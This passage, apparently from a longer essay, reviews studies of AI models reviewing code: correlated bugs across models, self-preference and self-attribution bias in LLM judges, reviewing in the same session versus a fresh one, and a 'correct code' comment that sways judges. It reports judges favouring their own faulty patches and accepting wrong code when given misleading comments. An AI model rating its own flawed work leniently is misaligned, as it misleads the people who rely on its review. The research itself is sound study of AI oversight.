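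The pairs are not independent observations, so the gap of ten percentage points shouldn't be read as the benefit of changing vendor. The 21 versions can form 121 identical pairs only if 16 versions share one failure pattern and two others share another. The counts by language fit this, with four of the 16 versions in Pascal, four in Python and eight in Rust. The two percentages therefore mostly reflect which agents happened to produce a single bug. They show that changing vendor can fail to remove a bug, but one bug isn't enough to estimate how often that happens.

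A few other failures arose because the specification allows two ways of measuring an angle. The two are equivalent in exact arithmetic but can give different results when the program compares rounded numbers. Versions from Gemini 3.1 Pro used one method, and the reference program used the other. A reviewer with the same specification could reasonably find nothing wrong with either.

### Voting across 224 problems

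Ron and colleagues had only one specification, so they can't say whether the circle bug is typical. Nogueira and colleagues used 224 problems from programming contests, twelve models and five programming languages. They discarded solutions that failed three basic tests and compared the failures of the rest. On average across the problems, about 66% of pairs failed the same tests significantly more often than chance would predict.

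To measure the practical benefit of independence, they simulated a majority vote among three or five programs, where the group passes a test if most of its members do. They then calculated the vote's gain over a single program as a share of the gain that independent programs would achieve. Suppose single programs solve 80% of problems, a vote among independent programs would solve 96%, and the actual vote solves 84%. The actual vote has then gained 4 of a possible 16 percentage points, or a quarter.

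Votes among programs from one model achieved 27% of the possible gain with three programs and 24% with five. Groups that included at least two models achieved 44% at either size. Mixing models helped each of the twelve in votes of three, but the results depended heavily on which models were combined. OpenAI's GPT-OSS and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash together achieved 59% with three programs and 69% with five, while one pair of weak models did worse in a vote of five than its programs did alone.

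The 44% figure isn't limited to groups of models from different vendors, because a mixed group could consist of closely related models, such as two versions of Claude Haiku. It is also less than half of what we would expect if the models' mistakes were independent. No mixed pair was more reliable than the best single model. GPT-OSS alone solved 98% of the problems on which its solutions had passed the basic tests, while the best pair reached 97%.

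Changing the prompt hardly helped. Nogueira and colleagues tried a plain instruction, a request to reason step by step, and a request for an unconventional solution. Votes among programs from the same prompt achieved 41% to 42% of the possible gain, compared with 44% for votes that mixed prompts. Asking a model for an unconventional solution therefore doesn't make its mistakes independent of those in its other programs. Changing the programming language helped slightly more, raising the figure from 37% to 44%.

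Failures overlapped more on edge cases, such as inputs of the maximum allowed size. The excess of joint failures rose from 2.0 standard deviations on ordinary tests to 3.4 on edge cases. Part of this increase arose because the measure grows with the number of tests, and each problem had ten ordinary tests and about 21 edge cases. With those counts, the two values correspond to phi correlations of roughly 0.7 and 0.8. Edge cases are easy to overlook, so a second reader would be most useful there, but the overlap is still high.

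Stronger models had more distinctive failures than weaker ones, the opposite of the trend in exam answers. The manual analysis suggests that this is because weaker models share many simple faults that stronger ones avoid. On one problem, 254 solutions timed out because they used a slow method. Four models wrote 209 of them, and the strongest of the twelve models wrote none. The exam and judging studies may have tested models at a later stage, when they no longer make simple mistakes but share the difficult ones that remain. The experiment can't settle this because none of its models was among the strongest available. Even the stronger models tended to repeat their own failures from one sample to the next.

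Programs that fail different tests can also share a fault. Nogueira and colleagues read about 650 faulty programs from 15 problems to find out why they failed. In one problem, 34 programs had 16 different patterns of failed tests, but most of the programs had the same flaw. They decided whether values on a grid were connected by looking at totals such as the grid's size, without checking where the values were. A reviewer that also assumed these totals were enough might approve every program with this flaw.

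### From writing a bug to missing it

How likely a model is to miss the kinds of bugs it tends to write depends on how it reviews code. If it solves the task independently and compares the results, it will miss any error that its own solution shares. Kim and colleagues tested an extreme form of this by using one model's exam answers as the answer key for the others. Wrong answers that matched the key counted as correct, which inflated the scores of weaker models, especially those related to the model that supplied the key.

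A reviewer can also look for faults in the code without solving the task first. *Broken by Default* (2026) offers direct evidence that this can expose a model's own bugs. The experiment used 89 pieces of AI-written code with security holes that Z3, an automated reasoning tool, had proved to be real. Each model was asked to check its own code for security vulnerabilities. The models identified 70 of the 89 pieces (79%) as vulnerable.

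This result rules out the strongest case against self-review, that a model can't detect any bug it would write. It doesn't show whether models are worse at finding their own bugs than other people's. For that, we would need to know how many of the same 89 holes other models find, and how often the same prompt leads a model to flag safe code. Security holes may also be easier to find than other bugs. Many follow well-known patterns, so a model can have learned the rule and still fail to apply it. The programmers who wrote the circumcircle programs may have believed that they had the right formula, and a general request to look for bugs might not change that.

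*When Does Verification Pay Off?* (2025), which studied 37 models on nine datasets, provides evidence on the other side. It found low gains when models checked their own solutions or those of their own family. The paper attributes this to the false positive rate, the share of wrong solutions that the checker accepts. That rate is much closer to what matters in code review than a count of joint exam errors, because it measures how the checker judges finished solutions.

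*Variation in Verification* (2025) found that the ability of the model that wrote a solution determines how easily a checker can detect its errors, while the difficulty of the problem mainly affects whether the checker recognises correct solutions. A reviewer may therefore find more of one model's bugs than another's because the two models differ in ability, rather than because of their families.

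Voting also differs from review because no program examines another, and two programs with the same bug outvote a correct third. Ron and colleagues simulated votes for every possible group of three from their 48 versions. Nearly a third of the groups still failed on some inputs, mostly because at least two members failed on the inputs that expose the circle bug. But voting cut the average number of failures from 387 for a single version to 131 for a group of three, partly because the very unreliable program almost always lost the vote. A reviewer that notices the bug can stop the change without a majority, even if it would have made the same mistake itself. However, it also reads the author's code and comments, which may persuade it that a mistake is correct, whereas programs in a vote don't influence each other. Review could therefore work better or worse than the voting results suggest.

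An experiment could test whether a model is more likely to miss a particular bug in review if it also tends to write that bug. Several models would each write many solutions to every task, and thorough tests would show which bugs each model tends to produce. All the models would then review all the programs, including correct ones, in fresh sessions with the same instructions.

Suppose that models which write the circle bug find it in 50% of the faulty programs, while models which get the circle right find it in 80%. The second group might just be better reviewers. An experimenter could check this by comparing both groups on a bug that neither tends to write. If the first group finds that bug in 70% of faulty programs and the second finds it in 75%, general skill accounts for about 5 of the 30 points. The other 25 would be evidence that models which tend to write the circle bug also tend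 to miss it. The experiment would need many different bugs because, as in the comparison of agents, a single one could be a special case.

Much of the material for such an experiment already exists. Ron and colleagues have published all their generated programs, and Nogueira and colleagues have published theirs together with the tests. The models that wrote the programs would still need to review them.

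## Experiments on models that judge their own output

Even a reviewer model that can recognize correct code could be too lenient with code from its own model. Self-preference bias is a judge's tendency to rate its own model's output higher than it deserves. Researchers have looked for this bias mainly in language models that act as judges. In a typical experiment, the judge reads a question and two answers, one of which it wrote, and picks the better one.

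### What a raw win rate mixes together

A judge may pick its own answer because the answer is better, because the judge believes the same falsehood that the answer rests on, or because it favours its own output. To keep these apart, write the score that a judge gives an answer as

score = Q + m + s,

where Q is the answer's true quality, m is the judge's mistake about its content, and s is a bonus that the answer gets only if the judge's own model wrote it. Self-preference bias is s. If a judge wrongly believes that a library function returns times in UTC, m is positive for every answer that relies on this belief, including answers from other models.

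Suppose three judges each compare 100 pairs of answers. Every pair has one right and one wrong answer, and each judge picks its own answer 60 times:

| Why the judge picks its own answer | Own answer is right | Picks own answer | Picks own answer when it is wrong | Picks another model's answer with the same mistake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Its answers really are better | 60 | 60 | 0 of 40 | 0 of 40 |
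| It believes the same falsehoods | 30 | 60 | 30 of 70 | 30 of 70 |
| It favours its own output | 30 | 60 | 30 of 70 | 0 of 70 |

The win rate is 60% in every row. An answer key is enough to identify the judge that deserves its wins. To tell the other two judges apart, the experimenter also has to replace the judge's wrong answer with another model's answer that makes the same mistake. Only a judge that believes the falsehood, rather than merely favouring its own answers, will still pick the replacement.

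When there is no answer key, researchers need another measure of quality. *Beyond the Surface* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) used the combined verdict of three other models. By this measure, Qwen2.5-72B slightly underrated its own answers when judging them against those of Llama-3.1-70B. It chose its own in 52.3% of cases, while the three other models chose Qwen's in 54.5%. The measure is rough, since it agreed with human annotators on only 74 of 100 pairs and can't reveal a mistake that all the models share.

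### Recognition and familiarity

The judges in these experiments usually aren't told who wrote what, so a bias towards their own output needs an explanation. An early explanation was that models recognise their own writing. In *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024) had models judge summaries of news articles and tested whether they could identify their own. The better a model was at recognising its own summaries, the more it preferred them, and the relation was roughly linear.

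Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri (2025), in *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, proposed instead that judges like familiar text, whoever wrote it. They measured familiarity by perplexity, which is low when a model finds a text easy to predict. A model reads text as a series of tokens, which are words or parts of words, and assigns a probability to each possible next token. If a text has n tokens and the model gave the i-th one the probability pᵢ, then

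perplexity = exp(−(1/n) Σ log pᵢ).

A model has a perplexity of 2 on a text if it gives every token a probability of one half, and a perplexity of 4 if it gives every token a probability of one quarter. Models tend to generate tokens to which they assign high probability, so their own text usually has a low perplexity for them.

Wataoka and colleagues first measured self-preference in eight models, using conversations in which people had chosen between two models' responses. GPT-4 agreed with people 94.5% of the time when they preferred its response, but only 42.5% of the time when they preferred the other model's. This difference of 52 percentage points was the largest among the eight models.

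Favouritism probably doesn't explain all of that gap. People preferred GPT-4's response in 88% of these pairs. Even an impartial judge would make more mistakes on the few pairs where GPT-4's response lost, because many of those were probably close.

To test their explanation, Wataoka and colleagues grouped the pairs by the difference in perplexity between the two responses. Four of the six models they could test favoured the more familiar, lower-perplexity response more strongly than people did. For most of the six, whether the model had written the response itself made little difference once the researchers accounted for perplexity. This is what we would expect if familiarity causes the bias. However, the researchers couldn't obtain perplexities for GPT-4, the most biased judge. One of the four models that strongly favoured familiar text also underrated its own responses overall, so this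 preference doesn't always produce self-preference.

### Wrong answers with a known answer key

Tasks with checkable answers let researchers measure how often a judge is right to prefer its own answers. In *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) tested eleven judges on mathematics problems, factual questions and short Python programs. Each judge compared its own answers with those of the same seven models. The researchers then looked at the pairs in which exactly one answer was correct.

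When the largest judges preferred their own answer, they were usually right. Qwen2.5-72B was right in 97% of such cases in mathematics. But when its own answer was wrong and the other was right, it still preferred its own in 86% of cases. The large judges did this in roughly 50% to 75% of such cases on the programming tasks.

These results are compatible because a strong model is rarely wrong. Suppose a judge's own answer is right in 90 of 100 pairs, and the judge picks it in 88 of those 90 and in 8 of the other 10. Then 88 of the 96 answers of its own that it picks (92%) are right, even though it picks 80% of its own wrong answers. The 80% matters more for code review, because a reviewer's job is to catch the author model's mistakes. Chen, Wei and colleagues found that judges picked their own wrong answers less often if they reasoned at length before giving a verdict.

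An answer key doesn't show whether the judge would have backed the same mistake from another model. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, tested this by replacing the judge's wrong answer with another model's wrong answer to the same question, while keeping the correct answer it was compared with. Across 37,448 comparisons, only 10.4% of the apparent self-preference exceeded the preference judges showed for other models' wrong answers. Some replacements gave a different wrong answer from the judge's, but the findings were similar when the researchers used only those that gave the same one.

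The models' preference for their own summaries disappeared in a rerun of Panickssery and colleagues' news summary experiment. GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 were 18 to 23 percentage points less likely to vote for an inferior summary when it was their own than when another model had written it.

Some self-preference remained for code. Seven of the eleven judges favoured their own faulty programs significantly more than other models' faulty programs, by between 1 and 10 percentage points. The gap was largest for Qwen2.5-72B, which gave its own faulty programs an average probability of 26% of being the better one, about 10 points more than it gave other models' faulty programs. The 26% is well below the rate Chen, Wei and colleagues reported for large judges on the same set of programming tasks, so the starting figures depend heavily on how researchers collect and score the verdicts.

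The remaining 90% of the effect still matters for code review, since the judge favors a faulty answer either way. Roytburg and colleagues kept the judge and changed the author. A team choosing a reviewer has to do the opposite, because the code is already written. If the judge favors a mistake because it learned something false, a reviewer from another family may not have learned the same thing. Changing the reviewer could therefore prevent more errors than the 10% suggests.

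### Newer judges and equally good answers

Another way to remove the effect of quality is to compare only answers that are about equally good. In *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro score the responses of 20 other models to 100 prompts on a ten-point scale. They treated two responses as equal if their average scores differed by at most 0.25 points. Each of the 20 models then judged equal pairs that included its own response, with each pair shown once in each order.

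A judge's vote for its own response counted only if it picked that response in both presentation orders. The baseline was how often the judge picked a given response in both orders when neither response was its own. LongCat-Flash-Chat, a model from the Chinese company Meituan, chose its own response in 74% of pairs, against a baseline of 43%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose its own in 19%, against a baseline of 42%. Eight models favoured their own responses, nine favoured those of other models, and three were close to neutral.

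This baseline corrects for judges that change their verdict when the order of the answers changes, but not for other preferences. A judge that likes long answers from any model and also writes long answers would still appear to favour itself. The results show that self-preference is not a general property of recent models, but they provide little evidence about code, which only three of the 100 prompts asked for.

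*Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) removed differences in writing style by having models choose from ready-made sentences. Ten models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, each made 30 selections of 20 story elements from a list of 200. The same models then rated all 300 selections on a seven-point scale, without being told which model had made each one. The models' choices were distinctive enough that a simple classifier could identify which of the ten had made a selection 51% of the time.

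GPT-5.5 rated its own selections 0.86 points higher than other models' selections, and Claude Opus 4.7 rated its own 0.51 points higher. But some models that rated their own selections highly also received high ratings from other judges. Chae and colleagues adjusted for the quality of each model's selections and the strictness of each judge, and left out two judges that gave nearly everything the same score. The average self-preference was then 0.003 points, which is practically zero.

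### The effect of an authorship label

Chae and colleagues then told each judge, sometimes falsely, whether a selection was its own or came from another language model, which they did not name. The judges gave an average of about 4.9 points to selections labelled as their own and 4.5 to those labelled as another model's. The effect was the same whether the label was true or false.

Six of the ten judges gave higher scores to work labelled as their own and lower scores to work labelled as another model's than they gave without labels. Claude Opus 4.7 showed only the increase, and GPT-5.5 showed only the decrease. This fits the idea that recognition matters, because a label names an author, which the judge might otherwise have to work out from the text. Familiarity can't explain the effect, since the selections were the same with and without labels.

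Ratings of story elements have no right answer, so a label may influence them more than it would influence a verdict on code that fails a test. In a follow-up with research proposals, the label "own" raised the overall score by only 0.2 points on a ten-point scale, and it lowered the score for feasibility. It is therefore unclear how much a label would change a verdict on a specific bug. As a precaution, a team can withhold the coding agent's name from its AI reviewer.

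### Bias towards models of the same family

If familiarity drives the bias, judges should also favour other models in their family, whose writing resembles their own. Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues (2025), in *Play Favorites*, collected human ratings of 5,364 responses from nine models and had the same models rate the responses. Their regression predicted each judge's rating from the human rating and the judge's general leniency, and estimated one bonus for responses the judge had written and another for responses from the rest of its family.

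The GPT models and Claude 3.5 Sonnet favoured their own responses, and GPT and Claude judges also favoured responses from other models in their own families. Llama and Mistral judges showed no family bias, and Llama 3 8B even gave its own responses lower scores. The self-preference was small, about 0.02 on a scale where most average ratings lay between 0.90 and 1. That gap can change the ranking of nearly equal models, but it would rarely decide whether a reviewer accepts a clearly broken program.

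In *Who Judges Matters*, Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) tested whether an answer does better with a judge from its own family than with other judges, which is closer to the question a software team faces. They used four model families with downloadable weights, and no model judged its own answers. Qwen's answers won 62.0% of the time with the Qwen judge and 54.4% with the other judges, a gain of 7.6 percentage points. Yi's answers also gained 7.6 points, winning 49.7% with the Yi judge and 42.1% with the others. Gemma's answers gained 8.4 points and Llama's gained 3.4.

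A comparison within each judge would have missed this. The Yi judge looks impartial in such a comparison because it supported Yi's answers no more than other families' answers, but every other judge rated Yi's answers lower. The Qwen judge supported its own family's answers 16 points more than other families' answers, but much of that gap arose because Qwen's answers were the strongest.

Familiarity may account for a large part of the family effect. The judges' typical perplexity was about 2 for text from their own family and 4 for text from other families. When Awuni and colleagues added familiarity to their statistical model, the estimated effect of family fell by 61%. They don't treat this as proof that familiarity causes the effect. Some of the remaining effect may come from shared errors, because a judge that makes the same factual errors as other models in its family will also favor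 their wrong answers more than other judges do.

The order of the answers was a bigger problem than model family. Swapping the two answers changed the winner in 55% of pairs. The models were also from 2024, so the size of the family effect may differ for current reviewers.

### Judges of Java and Python functions

Most of these experiments used general questions and included little code. Crupi, Tufano and colleagues (2025) studied code directly in *On the Effectiveness of LLM-as-a-judge for Code Generation and Summarization*. They asked eight models to write functions for 184 Java and 190 Python problems. The same models then judged all the functions, along with human solutions to the same problems. A judge saw the task description and one function, and decided whether the function was correct. Judging one function at a time is closer to code review than choosing between two answers, and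 the researchers could check each verdict by running tests.

They measured each judge's leniency with a bias coefficient:

bias = (functions judged correct − functions that pass the tests) / functions judged.

If a judge accepts 70 of 100 functions and only 40 pass, the coefficient is +0.30. A positive value means the judge accepts too many functions, and a negative value means it rejects too many. The coefficient can be zero even when some verdicts are wrong, because wrong acceptances and wrong rejections can cancel out.

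These are the values for Java from the five most reliable judges. The middle column is the simple average over the seven other models:

| Judge | Own code | Other models' code | Human code |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-turbo | +0.41 | +0.26 | −0.47 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | +0.13 | +0.08 | −0.72 |
| DeepSeek Coder 33B | +0.24 | +0.31 | −0.36 |
| CodeLlama 13B | +0.26 | +0.34 | −0.42 |
| CodeLlama 34B | +0.37 | +0.45 | −0.27 |

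Only GPT-4-turbo rated its own code significantly more generously than other models' code, and the effect size was negligible. DeepSeek Coder 33B and both CodeLlama judges overrated their own code less than any other model's code. GPT-4-turbo's second-highest value, +0.35, was for code by GPT-3.5-turbo, which could be a sign of bias toward its own model family.

The gap between human-written and AI-written code is much larger, but the coefficient exaggerates it. Crupi and colleagues kept only problems whose human solution passed the tests, so a judge could wrongly reject a human function but never wrongly accept one, and the coefficient for human code can't be above zero. Suppose a judge accepts 70% of all functions at random. If all the human functions work but only 30% of the AI-written ones do, its coefficient is −0.30 for human code and +0.40 for AI code, even though it treated both the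 same way.

Looking only at functions that work avoids this problem. GPT-4-turbo accepted 72% of all working Java functions but only 53% of those written by humans, so it must have accepted more than 72% of those written by AI. This could be a bias against human code. It could also be because the human solutions cover every problem, while the models' working solutions are mostly for easier problems, which are also easier to judge.

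Much newer models may have a similar tendency. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026), the research group Epoch AI tried six recent models on tasks from its own work and found that models preferred their own output to human work that Epoch AI judged better. But we can't tell from this whether the models favoured their own work in particular or would have preferred any AI-written work to a person's.

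For a software team, GPT-4-turbo's errors on faulty code are more worrying than its self-preference. It accepted half of the faulty Java functions, whoever wrote them. Crupi and colleagues also planted small defects in 332 functions that GPT-4-turbo and GPT-3.5-turbo had both correctly accepted, and both judges rejected at least 88% of the broken versions. These planted defects were much easier to catch than naturally occurring ones. Some of the rejections may have been luck, since GPT-4-turbo rejected 21% of the Java functions and 36% of the Python functions after a rewrite that left their behaviour unchanged.

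### From picking an answer to finding a defect

Results from paired comparisons apply most directly when a coding system generates several patches and a judge picks one. If the patches come from different models, a judge that favours its own family may pick the wrong one. A pull request reviewer usually sees only one change, so it can't spot a bug by comparing how two programs handle, for example, an empty list. It also has to explain what is wrong, whereas a judge can pick the better of two programs without working out why the other one fails.

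We can't predict how many defects a reviewer will miss from the size of its bias in paired comparisons. In a paired comparison, a one-point bias toward the reviewer's own model changes the verdict only if the two answers are within a point of each other. If a reviewer's suspicion scores for its own model's code are one point too low, the additional defects it misses are those whose scores drop below its reporting threshold. These might be 4% of all defects or 25%, and recall falls by the same number of percentage points. None of these experiments measured how many real defects lie close to a reviewer's threshold.

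A judge with no self-preference at all can still share blind spots with the author model, and hiding the author's name won't remove them.

If an authorship label makes a reviewer more lenient, developers can easily omit it by running the review in a new session. If the reviewer instead continues the conversation in which it wrote the code, that conversation already presents the code as its own, even without a label.

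## Experiments on reviewing in the same or a fresh session

When a developer asks a coding agent to review the change it has just made, the model receives the whole conversation again, with the new request at the end. In the earlier example of data leaking between customers, the conversation includes the user's theory that the key was wrong, the edits the agent tried and dropped, and its statement that it had fixed the leak. It does not include any file the agent never opened.

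A fresh session usually starts with review instructions, the diff and perhaps the original request. The reviewer can still open other files, but it doesn't have the agent's reasoning or a record of what the agent already checked. It also has less to read. Song (2026), in *Cross-Context Review*, puts a typical review at about 5,000 tokens and the session that produced the work at 50,000 or more.

A fresh session also changes where the patch appears in the conversation. A chat model receives a conversation as a series of labelled turns, some from the user and some from the model. The patch is in one of the model's turns in the original session, but in a user turn in a fresh session.

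### Early experiments on self-correction

Before coding agents were common, researchers tested whether models could correct their own answers to exam questions. In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) had models answer a question, criticise the answer and then answer again, with no outside feedback. On 200 school mathematics problems, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 95.5% to 91.5% after one round and to 89.0% after two.

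GPT-4 could correct some of its mistakes, and its accuracy rose to 97.5% when the researchers used the answer key to stop it from revising answers that were already right. The harm came from changing right answers to wrong ones, which would count as regressions in code review. GPT-4-Turbo's accuracy fell by between 0.5 and 3.5 percentage points after one round, depending on how the researchers worded the request to check its work. The experiment had no reviews in a fresh session, so it can't show whether reviewing in the same conversation caused the harm.

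Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, tested the effect of position directly by putting the same error in two places. In one version, the user's message contains both a question and a wrong answer, such as that 1 + 1 is 3. In the other, the wrong answer is the start of the model's own reply, and the model continues from there. Tsui calls the resulting loss the self-correction blind spot and defines it as

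1 − (accuracy with the error in the model's turn) / (accuracy with the error in the user's turn).

Here, "blind spot" means the proportional drop in a model's accuracy when an error is in its own turn instead of the user's, not a kind of defect that a reviewer regularly misses. On one set of mathematics problems, Claude Sonnet 4 reached the right answer 97.4% of the time when the error was in the user's turn and 65.5% when it was in its own, so its blind spot was 1 − 0.655/0.974, or about 33%. The average blind spot for 14 open-weight models was 64.5%.

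Those 14 models answer without reasoning at length first. Reasoning models, which current coding agents generally use, had a small or even negative blind spot. Tsui attributes the difference to training data. Typical training examples for non-reasoning models contain almost no self-corrections, and training one model further on 5,306 examples that do contain them reduced its blind spot by 76%.

The 64.5% figure probably overstates the problem for code review, because the test doesn't ask the model to check anything, and the model can end its reply after the wrong answer. When Tsui added the word "Wait" after the error, the blind spot shrank by 89%, and an explicit request for a review may have a similar effect. In *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning*, Silver, Sun and colleagues (2025) also found more self-correction than Tsui's average suggests.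 Open-weight models, including ones without special training for long reasoning, regularly fixed errors that the researchers had introduced into the models' reasoning.

Most of these errors were planted. Tsui also collected mistakes that three small models had made on their own and failed to correct, then presented each mistake in the user's turn to the model that had made it. The models reached the right answer in only 4% to 11% of cases. Some of the problems were very hard, and a reviewer only has to notice a fault, not solve the problem. Still, moving a mistake out of the model's own turn helps only if the model can recognise the mistake.

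### Rating the same patch in different positions

Self-attribution bias is a model's tendency to rate the same output higher when the conversation presents it as the model's own earlier turn. Unlike in the studies of self-preference, only the text's place in the conversation changes. In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues tested for this bias in ten models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1. The models wrote patches for real problems reported in open-source projects, and the projects' tests showed which patches worked. The models then rated each patch's correctness on a ten-point scale.

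The researchers asked for the rating in three ways. In the baseline, the patch appeared in a user's message in a new conversation. In the later-turn version, the patch appeared as the model's previous reply, and the user then asked for a rating. In the same-turn version, the model wrote the patch and rated it in a single reply.

For GPT-5's patches, the AUROC was 0.99 in a new conversation (the baseline), 0.92 in a later turn and 0.89 in the same turn. Given one working and one failing patch, GPT-5 would therefore rank them in the wrong order about 1%, 8% and 11% of the time, respectively.

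AUROC fell because ratings rose more for failing patches than for working ones. Suppose a reviewer rates a failing patch 3 and a working patch 8 in a new conversation, but 7 and 8 in the original conversation. If it accepts anything above 5, it would accept both patches in the original conversation. Raising the cutoff to 7.5 would fix this case, but no cutoff can separate the two when the failing patch is rated higher than the working one.

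The bias mostly disappeared when the patch came from another model. Claude Sonnet 4 rated GPT-5's patches with an AUROC of 0.99 even when the conversation presented them as Claude's own earlier reply. Khullar and colleagues conclude that a model must somehow recognise its own answer. A team that tests its reviewer on a fixed set of patches from other authors could therefore measure an AUROC of 0.99 but get only 0.89 in use.

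In a new conversation, telling a model that it or another model had written an insecure patch typically changed its risk rating by less than half a point out of ten, although naming the author did shift judges' scores for story elements. Letting Claude Sonnet 4 reason more didn't reliably reduce the bias. The models also tended to rate insecure patches as less risky, and to approve them more often, when the patches were their own earlier replies.

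The baseline of 0.99 is surprisingly high. GPT-5 could recognise nearly all of its own failing patches in a new conversation, so few of them can have come from false beliefs that it still held as a reviewer. The Claude reviewers in Shen and colleagues' study did much worse on changes to Django, with a d′ of about 1.15, which corresponds to an AUROC of roughly 0.79 if the evidence follows bell curves of equal width. The faults in GPT-5's patches may have been unusually easy to spot, in which case the conversation could have made a larger difference than it would for harder faults.

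The experiment also used short conversations in which the model wrote the patch in one step. In a real session, hours of reasoning in favour of a patch might strengthen the bias. The bias might also weaken as more turns follow the patch, since the effect was smaller in a later turn than in the same turn.

### Cross-Context Review and its re-analysis

Song tested whole reviews rather than ratings. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote ten pieces of Python code, ten technical tutorials and ten presentation scripts. Five errors were then planted in each, for a total of 150. The same model reviewed every item three times under each of four conditions.

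Song scores the reviews by F1, which combines precision and recall into one number:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

F1 is high only if both precision and recall are high. The reviewer in the earlier example, with a recall of 75% and a precision of 60%, has an F1 of 67%. These are the corrected results, averaged over the individual reviews:

| Review | What the reviewer has besides the item | Precision | Recall | F1 |
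|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same session | the conversation that produced it | 26.2% | 28.3% | 27.1% |
| Second pass in the same session | that conversation and the first review | 21.0% | 22.7% | 21.7% |
| Fresh session with the request | the original request | 27.4% | 21.8% | 23.8% |
| Fresh session without the request | nothing | 31.5% | 27.1% | 28.6% |

The first version of the study, from March 2026, reported that a fresh session without the request did significantly better than all the other conditions. That claim relied on the first run, in which the fresh session scored 37.2% and the same session scored 25.7%. In the second run, the same session scored higher, at 28.6% compared with 25.0% for the fresh session.

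Song checked the records again while reusing them for the October 2026 study *When Does a Second Model Help?*. For the third same-session run, 92% of the descriptions of findings appeared word for word in the script that had written the result files. Song couldn't confirm that these descriptions were the model's unedited output and excluded the run. It had scored 19.4%, so excluding it raised the same-session average from 24.5% to 27.1%. This reduced the fresh session's advantage from 4.1 points to 1.5, which is not statistically significant (p = 0.26). The other records from these four conditions also contain no raw model output, so Song describes them as unverified rather than clean.

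The advantage over a second pass in the same session remained significant, and Song concludes that a second look should happen in a fresh session. But the comparison may be unfair to the second pass. According to the experiment's script, the second-pass prompt asked the model to concentrate on parts it hadn't flagged. The second pass produced about as many findings as a single review, which suggests that Song scored only the findings from that pass. Errors that the model found in the first pass and didn't repeat would then count as misses.

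A fairer comparison counts every error that either of two reviews found. In the first run, the two same-session passes together found 53 of the 150 errors. Two fresh reviews together found between 45 and 64, depending on which runs Song combined. Neither arrangement has a clear advantage in this comparison.

Fresh and same-session reviews also found largely the same errors. The Jaccard overlap was 59.9% between a fresh and a same-session review, 52.2% between two fresh reviews and 61.8% between two same-session reviews. If the conversation had made the reviewer miss particular errors, a fresh review should have overlapped less with a same-session review than with another fresh one, but it overlapped slightly more.

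This doesn't rule out an effect of the conversation, because the experiment differs from a real self-review. Claude inserted the errors in separate sessions, so the original conversation probably contained no reasoning in favour of them. In the same-session review, the script also pasted the item into the user's message, which may have removed much of the effect of position that Tsui and Khullar et al. measured.

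The comparison between the same session and a fresh one also changes whether the reviewer can see the original request. Of the two kinds of fresh session, the one without the request scored higher, but the difference wasn't significant across runs. Language may also have distorted the scores, because many of the fresh reviews of the Korean items were in English, and the automatic scoring compared their wording with Korean descriptions of the errors.

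### Checking the same thing for hours

A long session can also keep an agent focused on the same issues. *When Are Parallel Subagents Effective for Coding?* (2026) describes a session in which GPT-6.1 Sol spent 8.2 hours trying to reproduce the behaviour of an existing program. By then, the only open item left on the agent's list was how the program colours code in different languages. The researchers let this session continue and started two fresh sessions from the same code.

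In the next hour, the continued session made 55 comparisons between its program and the original, 52 of them about the colouring of code. Only one of the 173 tests that still failed involved colouring. The continued session compared 6 features in that hour, while the fresh sessions compared 37 and 22. The fresh sessions passed additional tests within half an hour, but the continued session did not pass any more.

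This result comes from one continued session on one task, and the agents were writing code rather than reviewing it. On two other tasks the continued session kept improving, and a fresh session's early lead was only about half a point. But a reviewer that inherits the author's list of open questions could lose time in the same way.

### Claims that travel with the code

A fresh session removes the conversation but keeps whatever the author wrote in the code, including comments. *Don't Judge Code by Its Cover* (Moon, Hwang and colleagues, 2025) tested how easily comments can sway a judge. The researchers collected programs that people had submitted to programming contests, with one correct and one incorrect solution to each of 200 problems per language, and removed all the comments. Judges then read each program with the task description and decided whether it was correct. In one condition,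 the researchers added the comment "correct code" at the top.

These are the results for Python:

| Judge | Wrong programs rejected, no comment | Wrong programs rejected, with comment | Right programs accepted, no comment | Right programs accepted, with comment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 63.1% | 51.0% | 84.7% | 92.2% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 63.5% | 51.8% | 79.7% | 88.1% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 80.7% | 65.3% | 64.2% | 82.8% |
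| Llama 3.1 70B | 83.5% | 58.1% | 49.0% | 83.3% |

All four judges accepted more programs, both working and wrong. Their overall accuracy changed by less than five percentage points, and for Claude and Llama it rose, because they had been rejecting many working programs. The comment therefore mainly made the judges more lenient and hardly affected their ability to tell working programs from wrong ones. This is still a serious problem for a reviewer whose job is to find faults, since a two-word comment containing no evidence lowered Llama's recall of wrong programs by 25 points.

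Comments can also make a judge too strict. When Moon and colleagues added comments that misdescribed a program's purpose, GPT-4o accepted only 60.5% of the working Python programs. When Gemini was asked to write test cases before judging, the "correct code" comment lowered its accuracy on wrong programs by 6.7 points instead of 11.7, but its accuracy on programs without comments also fell.

Coding agents rarely write "correct code" at the top of a file, but they often make the same claim in more detail in a pull request description. The agent in the data leak example might write that the change "fixes the leak by adding the customer's ID to the key" and that all tests pass. A reviewer in a fresh session would read the agent's conclusion without the reasoning behind it, and so couldn't see that the agent had never looked for another cause.

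Moon and colleagues didn't test such descriptions, and their judges date from 2024 and early 2025. Such descriptions can still mislead newer reviewers. In *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) gave AI reviewers 1,000 pull requests from open-source projects, each with a bug that people later confirmed. The reviewers worked in fresh sessions and could read each pull request's title and description.

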